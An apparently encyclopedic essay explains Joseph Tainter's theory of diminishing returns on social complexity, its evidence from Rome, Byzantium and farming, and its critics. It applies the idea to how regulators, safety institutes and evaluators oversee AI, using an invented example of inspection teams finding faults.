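# Diminishing returns on complexity and the oversight of advanced AI

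## What complexity, marginal returns and oversight mean

Diminishing returns on complexity is the tendency of organized groups to gain less from each additional rule, office or specialist they add to deal with their problems. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter set out the idea in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) to explain why many ancient states fell apart. Economists had long described a similar pattern in farms and factories, and legal scholars later applied Tainter's version to the growth of law. Governments and companies now face the same problem with artificial intelligence (AI), because they also often respond to a new risk by adding a statute, a testing institute or another round of checks before release. If each added rule, test or agency achieves less than the one before it, what does that mean for the oversight of increasingly capable AI?

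Writers use "complexity" to mean several unrelated things, and readers often mistake "diminishing returns" for "no longer worth the money".

### Complexity in Tainter's sense

In 1988 Tainter described complexity as including a society's size, the number of its parts and how much they differ, the number of specialized roles, and the means of organizing these into a working whole. In *Introducing Social and Cultural Complexity* (2006), he gave a tighter definition that leaves out size: complexity is differentiation plus organization. Differentiation is the number of different kinds of part and role. Hunter-gatherer societies have at most a few dozen distinct social roles, while modern European censuses recognize 10,000 to 20,000 occupations. Organization is the degree to which the parts constrain one another and so make behaviour predictable. The constraint can come from a superior or from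 equals, as it does among the member states of the European Union.

Tainter calls a collection with many different parts but little organization "complicated" rather than complex. His best illustration is the cargo that American forces landed at Casablanca in 1942, which included some 500,000 types of item. By comparison, anthropologists had listed 3,000 to 6,000 "culture elements" for the native peoples of western North America. In his 1988 book, Tainter cited the 500,000 figure as a sign of how complex industrial societies are. By 2006 he had added that the cargo was not a complex system. Dockers had loaded it haphazardly, so guns reached the beach without gunsights, ammunition or crews, and medical supplies stayed on the ships for 36 critical hours.

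The same test applies to institutions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government formed new bureaus, which added differentiation, and tightened the constraints on behaviour, which added organization. Tainter does not discuss AI, but his definition is easy to apply to it. If six bodies in a country tested AI models, each with its own vocabulary and no duty to share results, the arrangement would be complicated. A law that required all six to use one test format, and required the regulator to wait for their findings, would make the system more complex without adding any bodies, because it would add organization.

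Complexity is different from size. An agency that hires ten more inspectors to do the same work as its current ones becomes larger and more expensive, but hardly more complex. It becomes more complex when it creates a new specialism, a liaison office or a second layer of review.

Computational complexity is a different concept again, measuring how quickly the steps or memory that a computation needs grow as the input gets larger. A licensing office with dozens of departments may only compare forms with a list, while one person drawing up a school timetable faces a problem whose difficulty rises steeply with the number of classes. Some research on organizations also uses this measure, so two scholars can write about the complexity of the same firm and mean different things. For example, *On the Relationship Between Organizational Complexity and Organizational Structuration* sorts organizations'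 tasks by their computational complexity and relates the result to how organizations structure themselves.

Structure also differs from behaviour. In *The Arrow of the Law in Modern Administrative States*, Ruhl and Ruhl (1997) call a structure complex when it has many components and intricate organization, and call behaviour complex when a system adapts and sustains itself. A system with a simple structure can behave complexly, and vice versa. Their examples of simple rules with unruly results include a dripping tap and a pinball, which follow fixed laws but move in ways nobody can predict far ahead. These examples illustrate only part of what they mean, because erratic motion is not adaptation. A hypothetical example of the reverse is a ministry with forty departments that gives every application the same answer. An overseer's elaborate structure is therefore not evidence that it can adapt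 to a new kind of AI system. Ruhl and Ruhl also argue that growth in legal structure eventually makes a society less adaptable, but that is a theory about law and does not follow from the distinction between structure and behaviour.

AI models are complex in another way. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) describes software with hundreds of billions of steps that people cannot currently interpret. This complexity is a property of the model being overseen. No definition can settle whether an opaque model needs an elaborate overseer.

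Tainter's definition gives no way to measure complexity, which affects everything built on it. Ericsson-Zenith (2006) raised this objection in *Joseph Tainter's Social and Cultural Complexity*, a reply to Tainter's post on an academic mailing list, and added that the definition did not clearly separate complexity from scale and diversity. Ericsson-Zenith proposed counting the steps that a task requires. By that count, the chaotic cargo at Casablanca was the more complex one, because soldiers needed more steps to put a weapon together. Tainter can reasonably reject this proposal, since it mostly replaces his concept with another. The complaint about measurement is harder to dismiss. Anyone who wants to plot benefits against complexity has to use a stand-in, such as spending, staff or the number of rules, and each of these can rise while complexity in Tainter's sense stays the same.

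### Total, average and marginal return

*Social complexity and sustainability* (Tainter, 2006) describes the energy, labour, money or time that people need to create, maintain and replace a more complex system, meaning one with more parts, more specialists and more regulation of behaviour. The return is what they get back. The total return is all the benefit from the effort, the average return is the total divided by the units of effort, and the marginal return is the extra benefit from one more unit. If *B*(*x*) is the benefit from *x* units of effort, the average return is *B*(*x*)/*x* and the marginal return is the slope of *B* at *x*.

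An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose teams of different sizes each spend a month looking for faults in the same AI system, and every ten inspectors cost $1 million. Ten inspectors find 60 faults, twenty find 90, thirty find 100 and forty find 98.

| Inspectors | Faults found | Extra faults from the last ten | Cost of each extra fault | Average cost per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
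| 10 | 60 | 60 | about $17,000 | about $17,000 |
| 20 | 90 | 30 | about $33,000 | about $22,000 |
| 30 | 100 | 10 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| 40 | 98 | −2 | nothing gained | about $41,000 |

The second and third groups of ten inspectors bring diminishing returns, because each helps less than the ten before it. The fourth ten brings negative returns, because the larger team costs another million dollars and finds two fewer faults. The cost of finding additional faults can be much higher than the average. Thirty inspectors find faults at an average of $30,000 each, but the last ten of those faults cost $100,000 each.

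Diminishing returns alone are not a reason to stop hiring inspectors. The third ten inspectors cost $1 million and catch ten more faults. If each fault would do $500,000 of damage, they prevent $5 million of harm and are worth hiring, but at $50,000 per fault they cost more than the harm they prevent. Only the fourth ten would be a mistake however much damage each fault would do, and that assumes all faults are equally serious. Real faults vary in seriousness, and the hundredth one found may be far worse than the first.

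Returns don't always fall from the start either. In the snowboard factory example in LibreTexts' *Production in the short run*, the first worker makes 15 boards and the fourth adds 40, because a few people can divide the work. The tenth adds only 5, and the eleventh reduces output by 5. A young institution may still be at the stage where each new specialist adds more than the last.

Auburn University's *Diminishing returns, law of* limits the economists' law to cases where a producer adds more of one input while at least one other input stays fixed and technical knowledge does not change. In a factory of fixed size, the extra workers eventually crowd one another, machines break down more often and supervision gets harder, until adding another worker reduces output. Tainter gives a different reason for falling returns on complexity. People first try general solutions that take few resources,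 so the problems that remain need solutions that take more. He warned in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* that the manufacturing case is "not exactly analogous" to the social one, though he borrowed its vocabulary.

Both mechanisms could apply to the inspectors. The first ten find the obvious faults and leave the harder ones for the rest, as in Tainter's explanation. Forty people sharing one set of test computers also get in each other's way, as in the factory. More computers would relieve the crowding, but the remaining faults would still be harder to find.

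The inspectors in the example are all alike, so it shows diminishing returns to effort, whereas Tainter's argument is about diminishing returns to complexity. To model his argument, the example would have to make the later additions new kinds of parts, such as a specialist unit, a coordinator or an appeals panel.

### Moving along a curve and shifting it

The figures in the table describe one AI system and one method of inspection. Going from ten inspectors to twenty puts more effort into the same problem, which is a move along the same curve. Changing the problem or the method shifts the whole curve. In CORE Econ's *Leibniz 3.6.1*, for example, a farmer named Angela learns a better technique and harvests more grain from the same hours of work. A tool that let ten inspectors find 90 faults in the system above would also shift the curve. In Tainter's account, a new technique or a new supply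 of energy likewise raises the marginal return for a while before it begins to fall again.

Curves can also shift the other way, and with AI this is the more troubling possibility, because the system being inspected keeps changing. In the invented example, suppose the developer releases a new model a year later whose faults are harder to detect. Ten inspectors would now find 45 of them, and twenty would find 70. The agency has also doubled its staff, so its records show 60 faults found by ten inspectors last year and 70 by twenty this year. An auditor who compares the two years will conclude that the second ten inspectors found 10 more faults, at $100,000 each. On the new model they actually found 25 more, at $40,000 each. The auditor has blamed the inspectors for a decline caused by the change of model, and may recommend cutting a team that is still doing well.

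To tell the two apart, someone has to vary team size and model separately. Sending teams of different sizes to inspect the same model shows the slope of the curve, and sending the same team to inspect the old and new models shows the shift. Yearly totals of staff and findings show neither. They also can't rule out that inspectors found less because the developer had fixed more beforehand, in which case fewer findings per inspector would be good news.

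### Who oversees AI

From here on, an oversight institution means a body that sets, tests or enforces limits on AI systems, inside or outside the company that builds them. In late 2026, most oversight comes from four kinds of institution. Regulators apply the law and can, within their statutory powers, require documents, order changes and impose penalties. The European Union's AI Act includes requirements for generative models. State safety institutes, which Britain, the United States and other countries set up after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, have the mainly technical role of studying the risks of advanced models and testing for them. Outside evaluators are companies and non-profit groups that probe models for dangerous abilities or examine developers' safeguards, generally with whatever access the developer agrees to give. Company safety teams test models before release, build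 safeguards and monitoring, and advise on whether a model is ready. They see more than the other three, but they report to the same executives as the staff who want to release the product.

How much the outside bodies can find depends heavily on what developers show them. Hadfield reported in early 2026 that the United States had no registration scheme specific to AI, although China registers algorithms and chatbots, and that what governments knew was largely what companies had chosen to disclose. She does not put this in terms of marginal returns, but disclosure corresponds to the fixed input in the economists' account. Ten more inspectors at a state institute will add little if the developer gives them the same documents as before, because hiring them only moves the institute along the curve. Fuller disclosure would shift the curve, because the existing inspectors could find more.

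## Tainter's argument that societies pay more for each gain in complexity

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter argued that falling returns on complexity can leave a society unable to survive a shock it would once have absorbed. Historians had blamed the fall of particular states on drought, invaders, bad rulers or peasant revolts. Tainter found these explanations incomplete because complex societies face such troubles all the time and usually survive them, so he looked for a change within the society itself.

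Tainter uses "collapse" narrowly, for a rapid loss of an established level of social, political or economic complexity. The loss must happen within a few decades, and the society must have been at that level, or growing towards it, for more than one or two generations. The Carolingian Empire broke up too soon to qualify, so he classes it as a failed attempt at an empire. He calls a slower or smaller loss "decline".

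### Four premises

The argument in the 1988 book has four premises:

1. Societies are organizations for solving problems.
2. They need energy to maintain themselves.
3. A more complex society costs more per head.
4. Investment in complexity, as a way of solving problems, often reaches a point of declining marginal returns.

Scholars disagree about why states arose. Some think propertied classes built them to protect their own wealth, while others think whole populations needed someone to coordinate them. Tainter's premise about problem-solving fits either view, because in both an institution responds to somebody's problem and somebody has to supply the resources for it. But a palace guard may solve a king's problem and do nothing for the farmers who feed it, so the return on complexity depends on whose benefit one counts.

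Before fossil fuels, the energy described in the second premise came mostly from human labour. Tainter cites the anthropologist Leslie White, who estimated that a society running mainly on human energy has about a twentieth of a horsepower per person, compared with hundreds or thousands in industrial societies. More complex societies need more labour per head because more people stop producing food and become officials, soldiers or other specialists, whom everyone else has to support.

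Only the last premise concerns returns. Tainter qualified it with "often" and acknowledged that returns were rising in some fields, perhaps including microprocessors.

### Why people use the cheap solutions first

Tainter argues that returns fall mainly because sensible people begin with whatever gives them the most for the least effort. When England ran short of wood, for example, people turned to coal, which was dirtier and cost more to dig and transport. As miners exhausted the easiest seams and dug deeper, the pits flooded, and mine owners eventually needed steam engines to pump out the water. Cleaning up pollution follows the same pattern. According to figures in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, removing all the organic waste from a sugar-processing plant costs 100 times more than removing 30% of it.

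Tainter thinks organizations develop in the same order, with part-time leaders before full-time ones and general administrators before specialists. Societies also seldom drop old arrangements, so they have to support each new layer while still maintaining the earlier ones.

Much of this extra complexity only restores what people had before. Tainter imagines a population that feeds itself at about 2,000 calories a day without administrators. The soil then deteriorates, or the population grows, and the society creates a hierarchy of administrators to manage farming. If the hierarchy succeeds, people eat 2,000 calories again, but now they have to support the administrators too.

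The officials have brought no gain over the past, but they prevented a famine, so they may have been well worth employing. The soil's decline shifted the whole curve, and Tainter treats the result as a falling return on administration. He often conflates such a shift with a falling return, which makes complexity look less useful than it may have been.

In Tainter's view, people don't add complexity for its own sake. He points to the !Kung of the Kalahari, who worked two and a half days a week to get all the food they needed and spent the rest of their time at leisure. Tainter (2011), in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, argued that a problem usually forces people to become more complex, and they must then find the energy to support the added complexity. He rejected the common idea that societies first had spare energy and then used it to grow more complex.

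### The curve and the point B1, C3

Tainter plots the benefit of complexity, *B*, against the level of complexity, *C*, as a curve that rises and then falls. He titles the diagram "the marginal product of increasing complexity", but the curve's height is the total benefit, and its slope is the marginal return.

| Level of complexity | Total benefit | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | B1, still rising | at its highest, and about to fall |
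| C2 | B2, the maximum | zero |
| C3 | back down to B1 | negative |

At C3 the society gets the same benefit as at C1 but also has to support everything it has added since. In the invented inspector example, this would be a team of sixty finding 90 faults, the same number that twenty inspectors once found.

In 2006 Tainter described the point B1, C3 on the diagram as one where complexity costs more than it brings in. The diagram doesn't measure costs and benefits in the same units, so it can't establish this. It shows only that the society once got the same benefit at a much lower cost.

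Tainter argues that societies continue to add complexity past C1 because new problems keep arising. Hunter-gatherers who run short of food can spread out over more land, but a crowded farming society usually can't, so it digs canals or appoints officials.

Tainter also describes what people would notice during this process. Between C1 and C2, taxes rise, inflation sets in and people try new beliefs and ways of life, as Romans did with foreign religions. Past C2, rulers impose rigid controls to try to increase efficiency. This sequence is a poor diagnostic test because it draws heavily on Rome, and a country can have inflation and new religions for many other reasons.

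### From falling returns to collapse

Falling returns weaken a society but don't destroy it by themselves. One danger is that a society spending more and more on routine upkeep uses up its stores and spare capacity, and then has to meet a war or a failed harvest from its ordinary budget. Even if it copes, it is weaker when the next shock comes. The 1988 book compares two Roman crises. Rome survived major defeats by Hannibal in the third century BC, but the battle at Hadrianople in AD 378 did it severe harm, even though the losses were smaller relative to its size.

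The other danger is that people find they would do better outside the state. Their taxes go up while roads decay and the frontier goes undefended. Some regions try to break away. Peasants seldom win a revolt without allies among the better-off, but they can stop caring whether the state survives. Tainter notes that overtaxed peasants in the later Roman Empire offered invaders little resistance.

Tainter therefore thinks that collapse can be a sensible way for a society to save resources. North Africa became more prosperous under the Vandals, who took it from Rome, and declined again after the emperor Justinian reconquered it and brought back imperial taxes. Tainter doesn't extend this view to industrial countries, where most people couldn't grow their own food and a collapse would cause an overwhelming loss of life.

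### Evidence from farms, schools, hospitals and offices

Tainter's clearest figures come from farming in northern Greece, where he reports that labour is about 15 times as productive when farmers work about 200 hours per hectare a year as when they work 2,000. He must mean the productivity of the last hour worked, which his earlier book graphs as marginal productivity. If he meant the average hour, the farmer who worked 200 hours would harvest more than the one who worked 2,000, and Tainter says the opposite.

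American dairying shows a smaller decline. Between 1850 and 1910 farmers extended milking into the winter, fed their cows better and met stricter standards of hygiene. According to *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the yearly yield per cow rose from 2,371 to 3,570 pounds of milk, while the work per cow rose from 77 to 141 hours. Output per hour fell by 17.5%, from 30.8 to 25.4 pounds. By these figures, each added hour yielded only about 19 pounds. Some of the added work went into making the milk cleaner, a benefit that pounds per hour don't measure.

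For education, Tainter used American costs from 1957–58. Raising children before school cost the country about $886 million a year for each age group, mostly in income that parents gave up, and college cost about $2.5 billion for each year of study. In 1988 he put the increase at 284%, and in 2006 he put it at 1,075% per head. Both numbers are actually ratios, of about 2.8 to one and 10.75 to one. The second is larger mainly because it accounts for only a third of young people going to college.

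College may teach more valuable things than earlier schooling, so its higher cost doesn't prove that the returns on education fall. Better evidence comes from S. G. Strumilin's 1924 study of Soviet workers. He found that each of the first two years of schooling raised a worker's skills by 14.5%, the third year by 8%, and each of the next three by only 4% to 5%.

Tainter's health figures are weaker evidence than they look. The United States spent 3.3% of its national product on health in 1930, when life expectancy was 59.7 years, and 10.5% in 1982, when it was 74.5. Tainter divides life expectancy by the share spent and concludes that the productivity of health care fell by more than 57%. But this treats every year of life as a product of health spending. By that measure, Americans in 1982 would have had to live to about 190 for productivity to hold steady. Returns may well have fallen, since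 doctors conquered the cheaper diseases first, but we can't tell from the ratio by how much.

Tainter's evidence on administration begins with C. Northcote Parkinson, who mocked the growth of the British Admiralty. Between 1914 and 1967, its officials increased from 4,366 to 33,574, while its ships fell from 542 to 114. Parkinson blamed self-serving bureaucrats. Tainter disagreed, because the sociologist Reinhard Bendix had found that administrative staff also grew relative to production workers in private industry. Bendix's figures cover the United States, Britain, Sweden, France and Germany for selected years between 1895 and 1950. Tainter reasoned that firms that depend on efficiency were unlikely to all tolerate useless managers, and concluded that complex organizations need more people to process information and coordinate their parts.

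That is plausible, but it leaves a gap in the argument. The farm figures mainly measure the return on extra work, not on complexity. The office figures come closer to measuring complexity but don't show what the added administrators achieved. Tainter also used patent counts, which economists interpret in different ways.

### Rome, from plunder to a larger state

Tainter acknowledges in the 1988 book that no ancient society that collapsed kept the records needed to test his theory numerically. He asks instead whether the theory makes sense of three cases: the western Roman Empire (which left by far the most documents), the Maya of the southern lowlands, and the Chaco society of the American Southwest.

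Conquest was profitable for the Romans at first, and wealth from the peoples they defeated funded the next war. In 167 BC they seized the treasury of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. In 130 BC they annexed Pergamon and doubled the state budget from 100 million to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey raised it to 340 million after conquering Syria in 63 BC.

However, the Romans could plunder a conquered land only once, and they had to pay for its garrisons and governors every year. Beyond the rich Mediterranean lands, they met either a strong rival in Persia or peoples too poor to repay the cost of conquest. Augustus, the first emperor, largely ended the expansion. He maintained 25 legions on an income of about 500 million sesterces a year, and about 200,000 families received free wheat. The state now had to raise its money mostly from each year's harvest, and some provinces, such as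 Spain and Macedonia, cost more to run than they brought in.

Taxes covered spending in an ordinary year but not during a serious war. From AD 64 emperors covered the shortfall by putting less silver in the denarius, the main silver coin. Its average silver content fell from 92% under Nero to 76% under Marcus Aurelius a century later and 58% under Septimius Severus, who died in 211. Marcus Aurelius, who fought Germanic tribes during a plague that killed up to a third of the people in some areas, also auctioned off imperial valuables. Soldiers' pay rose from 225 denarii a year under Augustus to 750 by 235. Tainter sees debasement as a way of making future generations pay for present crises.

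Between 235 and 284 the Roman Empire almost fell apart. Tainter counts 26 legitimate emperors and perhaps 50 usurpers in those years. Diocletian, who ruled from 284 to 305, and Constantine after him rescued it by building a larger and more complex state. The army had already grown from just over 300,000 before the crisis to about 400,000, and they increased it to between 500,000 and 600,000. Diocletian divided the provinces into smaller ones, shared power among four rulers, each with his own court, and may have doubled the bureaucracy. The government demanded the same land tax whether or not anyone had farmed the land, held whole villages liable for their members' taxes and forced sons into their fathers' occupations.

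This state gained no new land and produced no larger harvests. Farmers who couldn't pay their taxes left, and by the reign of Valens (364–378) between a third and a half of the farmland in some provinces was abandoned. With fewer farmers, the state had less revenue and fewer recruits. The western government came to rely on Germanic troops, and in 476, when it could no longer pay them, they deposed the last emperor in Italy.

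Tainter interprets the later spending as the empire paying more and more just to maintain what it had. Yet the western empire lasted 170 years after Diocletian gave up power, and it might have ended in the third century without these reforms. The expansion of the state may have been worth its cost for decades before it became ruinous. Tainter gives fairly detailed figures for the growing cost, but he has no similar series for the benefits.

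### Byzantium, which survived by simplifying

The eastern half of the empire, usually called Byzantium, had richer provinces and a shorter northern frontier, and it outlived the west. Its worst crisis came later. A plague that began in 541 killed between a quarter and a third of the population. In the early seventh century the empire fought a 26-year war against Persia that only restored the old borders, and Arab armies then took Syria, Palestine and Egypt, its wealthiest provinces.

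The emperors couldn't copy Diocletian, because there was too little left to tax. In Tainter's account, Heraclius halved military pay in 616, and the government halved it again in about 659. When it could not afford even the reduced pay, it gave soldiers land in return for hereditary service. Soldiers now supported themselves, so the state needed only a simpler financial administration. It also merged civil government in the provinces into the army.

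Soldiers fought better for their own farms, and the empire got more defence for its money. It recovered Greece in the eighth century, nearly doubled in size after 840, and reached the Danube again under Basil II in the early eleventh century. Tainter calls such systematic simplification "truly rare". It was also painful, as cities shrank to fortified hilltops and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic. The greatest gains in territory came almost two centuries after the second pay cut. The government simplified only when it had run out of money for the old system.

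### Growth paid for by a subsidy

Tainter finds a different outcome among European states since about 1500. They competed in an arms race in which each new gun or fortress gave an advantage only until rivals copied it. Several armies grew tenfold between 1500 and 1700. Siena spent so much on modern fortifications against Florence that it had no money left for its army, and it lost its independence.

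Europe as a whole could sustain its growing complexity because it found subsidies, meaning new supplies of energy, wealth or technique that let a system support more complexity. The first came from colonies, and later ones came from fossil and nuclear fuels. Tainter credits this partly to ingenuity and partly to luck, since the new resources happened to be there.

He therefore describes three possible outcomes: collapse, as in western Rome; simplification, as in Byzantium; and further growth sustained by a subsidy, as in modern Europe. The subsidy brings only temporary relief, which Tainter draws as a second rise in the curve before it levels off again. Roman conquest had followed this pattern, with returns highest when Rome plundered the lands it conquered.

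### Collapse needs a power vacuum

Falling returns lead to collapse, in Tainter's sense, only where no neighbour is strong enough to take over. Otherwise, a neighbour absorbs the failing state's land and people, who remain part of a complex society. *The Collapse of Complex Societies* gives the Ottoman Empire as an example of a state that lost its territory piece by piece to rivals without collapsing.

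Competing neighbours of roughly equal strength also force one another to keep spending on complexity. None can cut its army or administration alone without risking conquest, so all carry on even when the returns are poor. Tainter thinks such groups collapse together if they collapse at all, and he explains the nearly simultaneous fall of the Maya cities this way. He wrote in 1988 that the modern world was full of complex states and had no power vacuums left. A failing country would be taken over by a stronger one, be rescued, or make its own people bear the cost, so he concluded that any future collapse would be global.

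This condition makes the theory harder to refute, because strong neighbours could explain why a state with falling returns hasn't collapsed. It also fits poorly with Byzantium, which cut its costs while Arab armies were raiding it almost every year. A state with strong rivals can evidently simplify if doing so gives it more military strength for the money. The 1988 argument is more convincing about states that disarm than about states that find a cheaper way to defend themselves.

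### What Tainter says about the present

Interviewers keep asking Tainter whether collapse is near. Jim Baer billed a 2026 interview on The Puck podcast, *Complexity, Energy, and the Fragility of Modern Civilization*, as a lesson about the future of the global economy. In *Fragile, impermanent things*, an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, McKenzie asked him whether "tipping point" was a good metaphor for collapse. Tainter has not given them a prediction. The host of the Planet Critical podcast reported with surprise in *Why Complex Societies Collapse* (2025) that Tainter saw nothing special about today's world. Lael Gilbert of Utah State University, where Tainter taught, describes his outlook as "measured optimism".

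A consultant who writes as Paul Arbair explains in Resilience's *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the ‘Great Simplification’* (2026) that Tainter, now retired, built his theory on changes that took centuries, so a few years of bad news can neither confirm nor refute it. Arbair still applies the theory to the present, and Arbair's own suggestion is that today's overlapping crises share a cause, the falling returns on complexity.

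Tainter has, however, written about modern societies in general terms. In the last chapter of the 1988 book, which is partly about them, he warned that industrial countries would eventually need a new source of energy, though he thought the major powers could withstand falling returns "well into the future". Tainter (1995), in *Sustainability of Complex Societies*, again called for more energy to support problem solving. But he has been unwilling to read current events as signs of collapse.

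By 2006 Tainter was also applying the theory to problem-solving institutions in general, and he warned that institutions, like societies, could be destroyed by the cost of sustaining themselves. His modern example of the Byzantine strategy was the many businesses that had cut costs and simplified their management over the previous 25 years.

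## How well the evidence supports Tainter

Some of the four premises of Tainter's argument have much stronger evidence than others. Few people would dispute that societies need energy, or that complex ones use more of it per head. It is much harder to show that societies add complexity to solve problems, that the returns eventually fall, and that falling returns lead to collapse.

### Energy, cost and the missing measure

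*The computational power of a human society* (Wolpert and Harper, 2024) estimates that the first humans harvested a few thousand kilocalories a day per person, not much more than their bodies needed. People today use between 10,000 and 100,000. The increase fits Tainter's premises about energy and cost. But modern people also spend energy on heating, travel and comfort, so the figures don't show how much energy goes into maintaining a complex society.

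Wolpert and Harper acknowledge that social complexity has been "famously difficult" to measure, and they propose counting a society's distinct occupations. This would measure differentiation, which is half of Tainter's definition, but not organization. An army whose many specialists never received their equipment would score as highly as one that functioned. Other researchers have used other measures, including the number of administrators, the size of an army and the tonnage of a whaling fleet.

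### Whose problems complexity solves

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, offers a rival to the premise that societies are problem-solving organizations. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) uses "Goliath" to mean a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. He prefers this term to "civilization" because he thinks early states such as Egypt and Rome had domination in common more than civility.

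In a podcast interview with The Great Simplification (2025), Kemp explained collapse by what he calls diminishing returns on extraction. Wealth and power tend to bring more of both, so inequality grows. Eventually a society has more rich and ambitious people than high offices, and they fight one another while the poor get poorer. Kemp takes this part from Jack Goldstone and Peter Turchin. To satisfy its elite, the state conquers more land and works its mines and fields harder, at a rising cost. It becomes fragile, and then a war, drought or disease brings it down.

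Kemp also argues that rulers so often fail to act on warnings because a small group makes the decisions, and its members benefit from the existing arrangements and feel the effects of a crisis last.

Tainter and Kemp both think Rome's later conquests brought poor returns, but they disagree about what the spending was for. If officials and soldiers mostly solve problems, as Tainter thinks, an overburdened state should look for cheaper solutions. If officials and soldiers mostly maintain the position of an elite, a leaner administration might extract just as much from everyone else.

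Kemp's historical evidence includes a series of early settlements, from Çatalhöyük in modern Turkey to Tiwanaku in South America, that began fairly equal and became unstable after inequality had grown. This sequence is consistent with both theories, because a settlement that gains rulers, priests and guards becomes both more unequal and more complex in Tainter's sense. Kemp also cites modern research by Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett, who found that American states and wealthy countries with high inequality have more violent crime and less trust in public institutions. These findings are correlations, and none of the places studied has collapsed. Separating the theories would require evidence from societies where either administration or inequality grew without the other.

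### The choice of cases

The anthropologist Edmund Leach attacked Tainter's evidence in a 1988 review for the London Review of Books. He called the cases a "very non-random sample" and listed what Tainter had left out, including classical Greece, Korea, Japan, Iran and most of Chinese history. The complaint is serious because Tainter mainly chose societies that had collapsed and then looked for falling returns in them. To show that falling returns cause collapse, he would also have to examine complex societies that lasted, and find that their returns had fallen less or that something else had saved them.

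Leach also thought that much of what archaeologists say about how ancient societies ended is guesswork. His example was the Harappan civilization of the Indus valley. Early in the 1988 book, Tainter describes it as highly centralized, but nearly 200 pages later he reports research suggesting it was several independent states. If scholars can't tell whether a society had one government or several, they have little hope of working out what resources its government used and what it achieved.

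Tainter cited Leach's fieldwork on the Kachin of Burma as evidence that even simple societies collapse when leaders expand their power and give too little back. Leach denied having argued this. He wrote that the egalitarian Kachin communities were not the remains of collapsed hierarchical ones, and that most of them were larger than the hierarchical communities.

Leach's charge of circular reasoning is less convincing. He said that Tainter had defined collapse and complexity so that "if you have the one you lose the other". That is true, but it doesn't make Tainter's explanation circular, because he attributes collapse to falling returns, and a society can be very complex without them. The argument would be circular, however, if the only evidence that an ancient society's returns had fallen were its later collapse.

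The archaeologist Guy Middleton (2012) found wider confusion about what scholars are trying to explain. *Nothing Lasts Forever* compares several definitions of collapse. Tainter's definition concerns political and social complexity, while Jared Diamond's, in *Collapse*, includes a drastic fall in population. George Cowgill would not use the word for an empire that breaks up into smaller states, because each state may be as complex as before. Middleton concludes that political units collapse while peoples and cultures often carry on, as the Maya and the Mycenaean Greeks did. This supports Tainter's decision to define collapse in political terms.

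Middleton's examples also show how easily historians can read decline into the years before a collapse. China's Western Zhou dynasty, one of the societies on Tainter's list, ended in military defeat in 771 BC. One historian describes a long weakening before the defeat but also blames the last king's mistaken strategy. Another thinks 771 would have seemed much like the years on either side of it. Middleton adds that the supposed signs of decline also appear in societies that don't collapse. Rising taxes and debased coins are therefore weak evidence for Tainter unless they were less common in states that survived.

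In *Introducing Collapse*, the opening chapter of a later book, Middleton criticizes a news report that attributed the end of the Classic Maya to a moderate drought. The scientists whose work it covered had described a complex process that took two centuries, and Middleton agrees with that description. The Maya are one of Tainter's three main cases, but by his definition a collapse takes no more than a few decades. Individual cities may have fallen that fast, but the region as a whole seems closer to what Tainter calls decline.

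Tainter has criticized other people's cases on similar grounds. In *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse* (2006), he objects to Diamond's use of Pitcairn and Henderson islands, which were too small and poor in resources for anyone to live there long without outside supplies. He remarks that if supply ships stopped reaching the International Space Station, historians would not draw wider lessons from the crew's fate.

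The same article contains unusually good figures for an ancient state. The Third Dynasty of Ur, which ruled southern Mesopotamia from about 2100 to 2000 BC, extended the irrigation system and set up a bureaucracy to collect taxes. Too much irrigation brought salty groundwater up into the fields. Average harvests fell from 2,030 litres per hectare a few centuries earlier to 1,134, even though farmers sowed twice as much seed. By 1700 BC farmers got only 718 litres for the same labour.

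In this case a state extended an elaborate system and its farmers got less for their work, which is close to what Tainter's theory predicts. But salt caused the damage, and a simpler society that watered its fields as heavily would have suffered too. The figures also leave out what the bureaucracy cost.

### Models that reproduce the curve

Because ancient records can't show how returns on complexity changed, some researchers have turned Tainter's argument into mathematical models. A model can show that a mechanism would lead to collapse if it operated, but not that it did operate in Rome or anywhere else.

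Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, simulate a society of 400 members joined by random links. All of them start as labourers, who produce energy. Whenever the society produces too little, it turns one well-connected labourer into an administrator. Administrators produce nothing, but they make the labourers linked to them more productive. The society's output is

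*E* = *R*(*L* + *C*^φ)

where *L* is the number of labourers without an administrator, *C* is the number with one, and φ is slightly more than 1. *R* stands for the problems a society faces. It is usually close to 1, but occasionally a bad year makes it much lower.

In one of their simulations, φ is 1.05. In the best possible year, 400 labourers without administrators produce 400 units. If 30 of them become administrators and coordinate all the other 370, the formula gives about 497 units. Output falls to about 399 with 100 administrators and 261 with 200. The first administrators raise output because each coordinates many previously uncoordinated labourers, but once every labourer is coordinated, adding an administrator only removes a producer.

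Suppose the society needs 400 units. With 100 administrators it falls short even in the best year, so it appoints another, which reduces output further and guarantees another shortfall. The society keeps appointing administrators until it has no producers left.

Schunck and colleagues found that making administrators more effective, which raises φ, or letting members switch between the two roles at random can delay or prevent collapse. Collapse becomes unlikely once at least one of the 400 members switches per round on average, although slower switching can bring collapse sooner because it spreads administrators through the network. In a simulation with fast switching, the society ended up with slightly more administrators than labourers and about half the energy it needed. Schunck and colleagues count this as survival because output never reached zero.

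Except through random switching, the model society cannot remove an administrator. It responds to every shortage by appointing one more, even when administrators caused the shortage, so collapse follows largely from the model's rules. Schunck and colleagues defend these rules by citing Tainter's view that societies seldom simplify deliberately. But that view is one of the claims that needs testing, and Tainter's own work includes a counterexample, Byzantium. The model does support the narrower conclusion that an organization will eventually have too few people doing the work if it responds to each failure by adding a coordinator and can never remove one.

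Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, start from natural resources instead. In their model, an economy grows by using up resources. Part of the economy turns into bureaucracy, which includes the army, the nobility and the priests, and all of it eventually becomes pollution. Bureaucracy raises production a little but drains the economy that supports it.

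In this model, production rises and then falls as the bureaucracy grows, much as in Tainter's diagram. When the bureaucracy later shrinks, production stays below what it was when the bureaucracy was last that size, so cutting the bureaucracy during the decline doesn't bring back the earlier prosperity.

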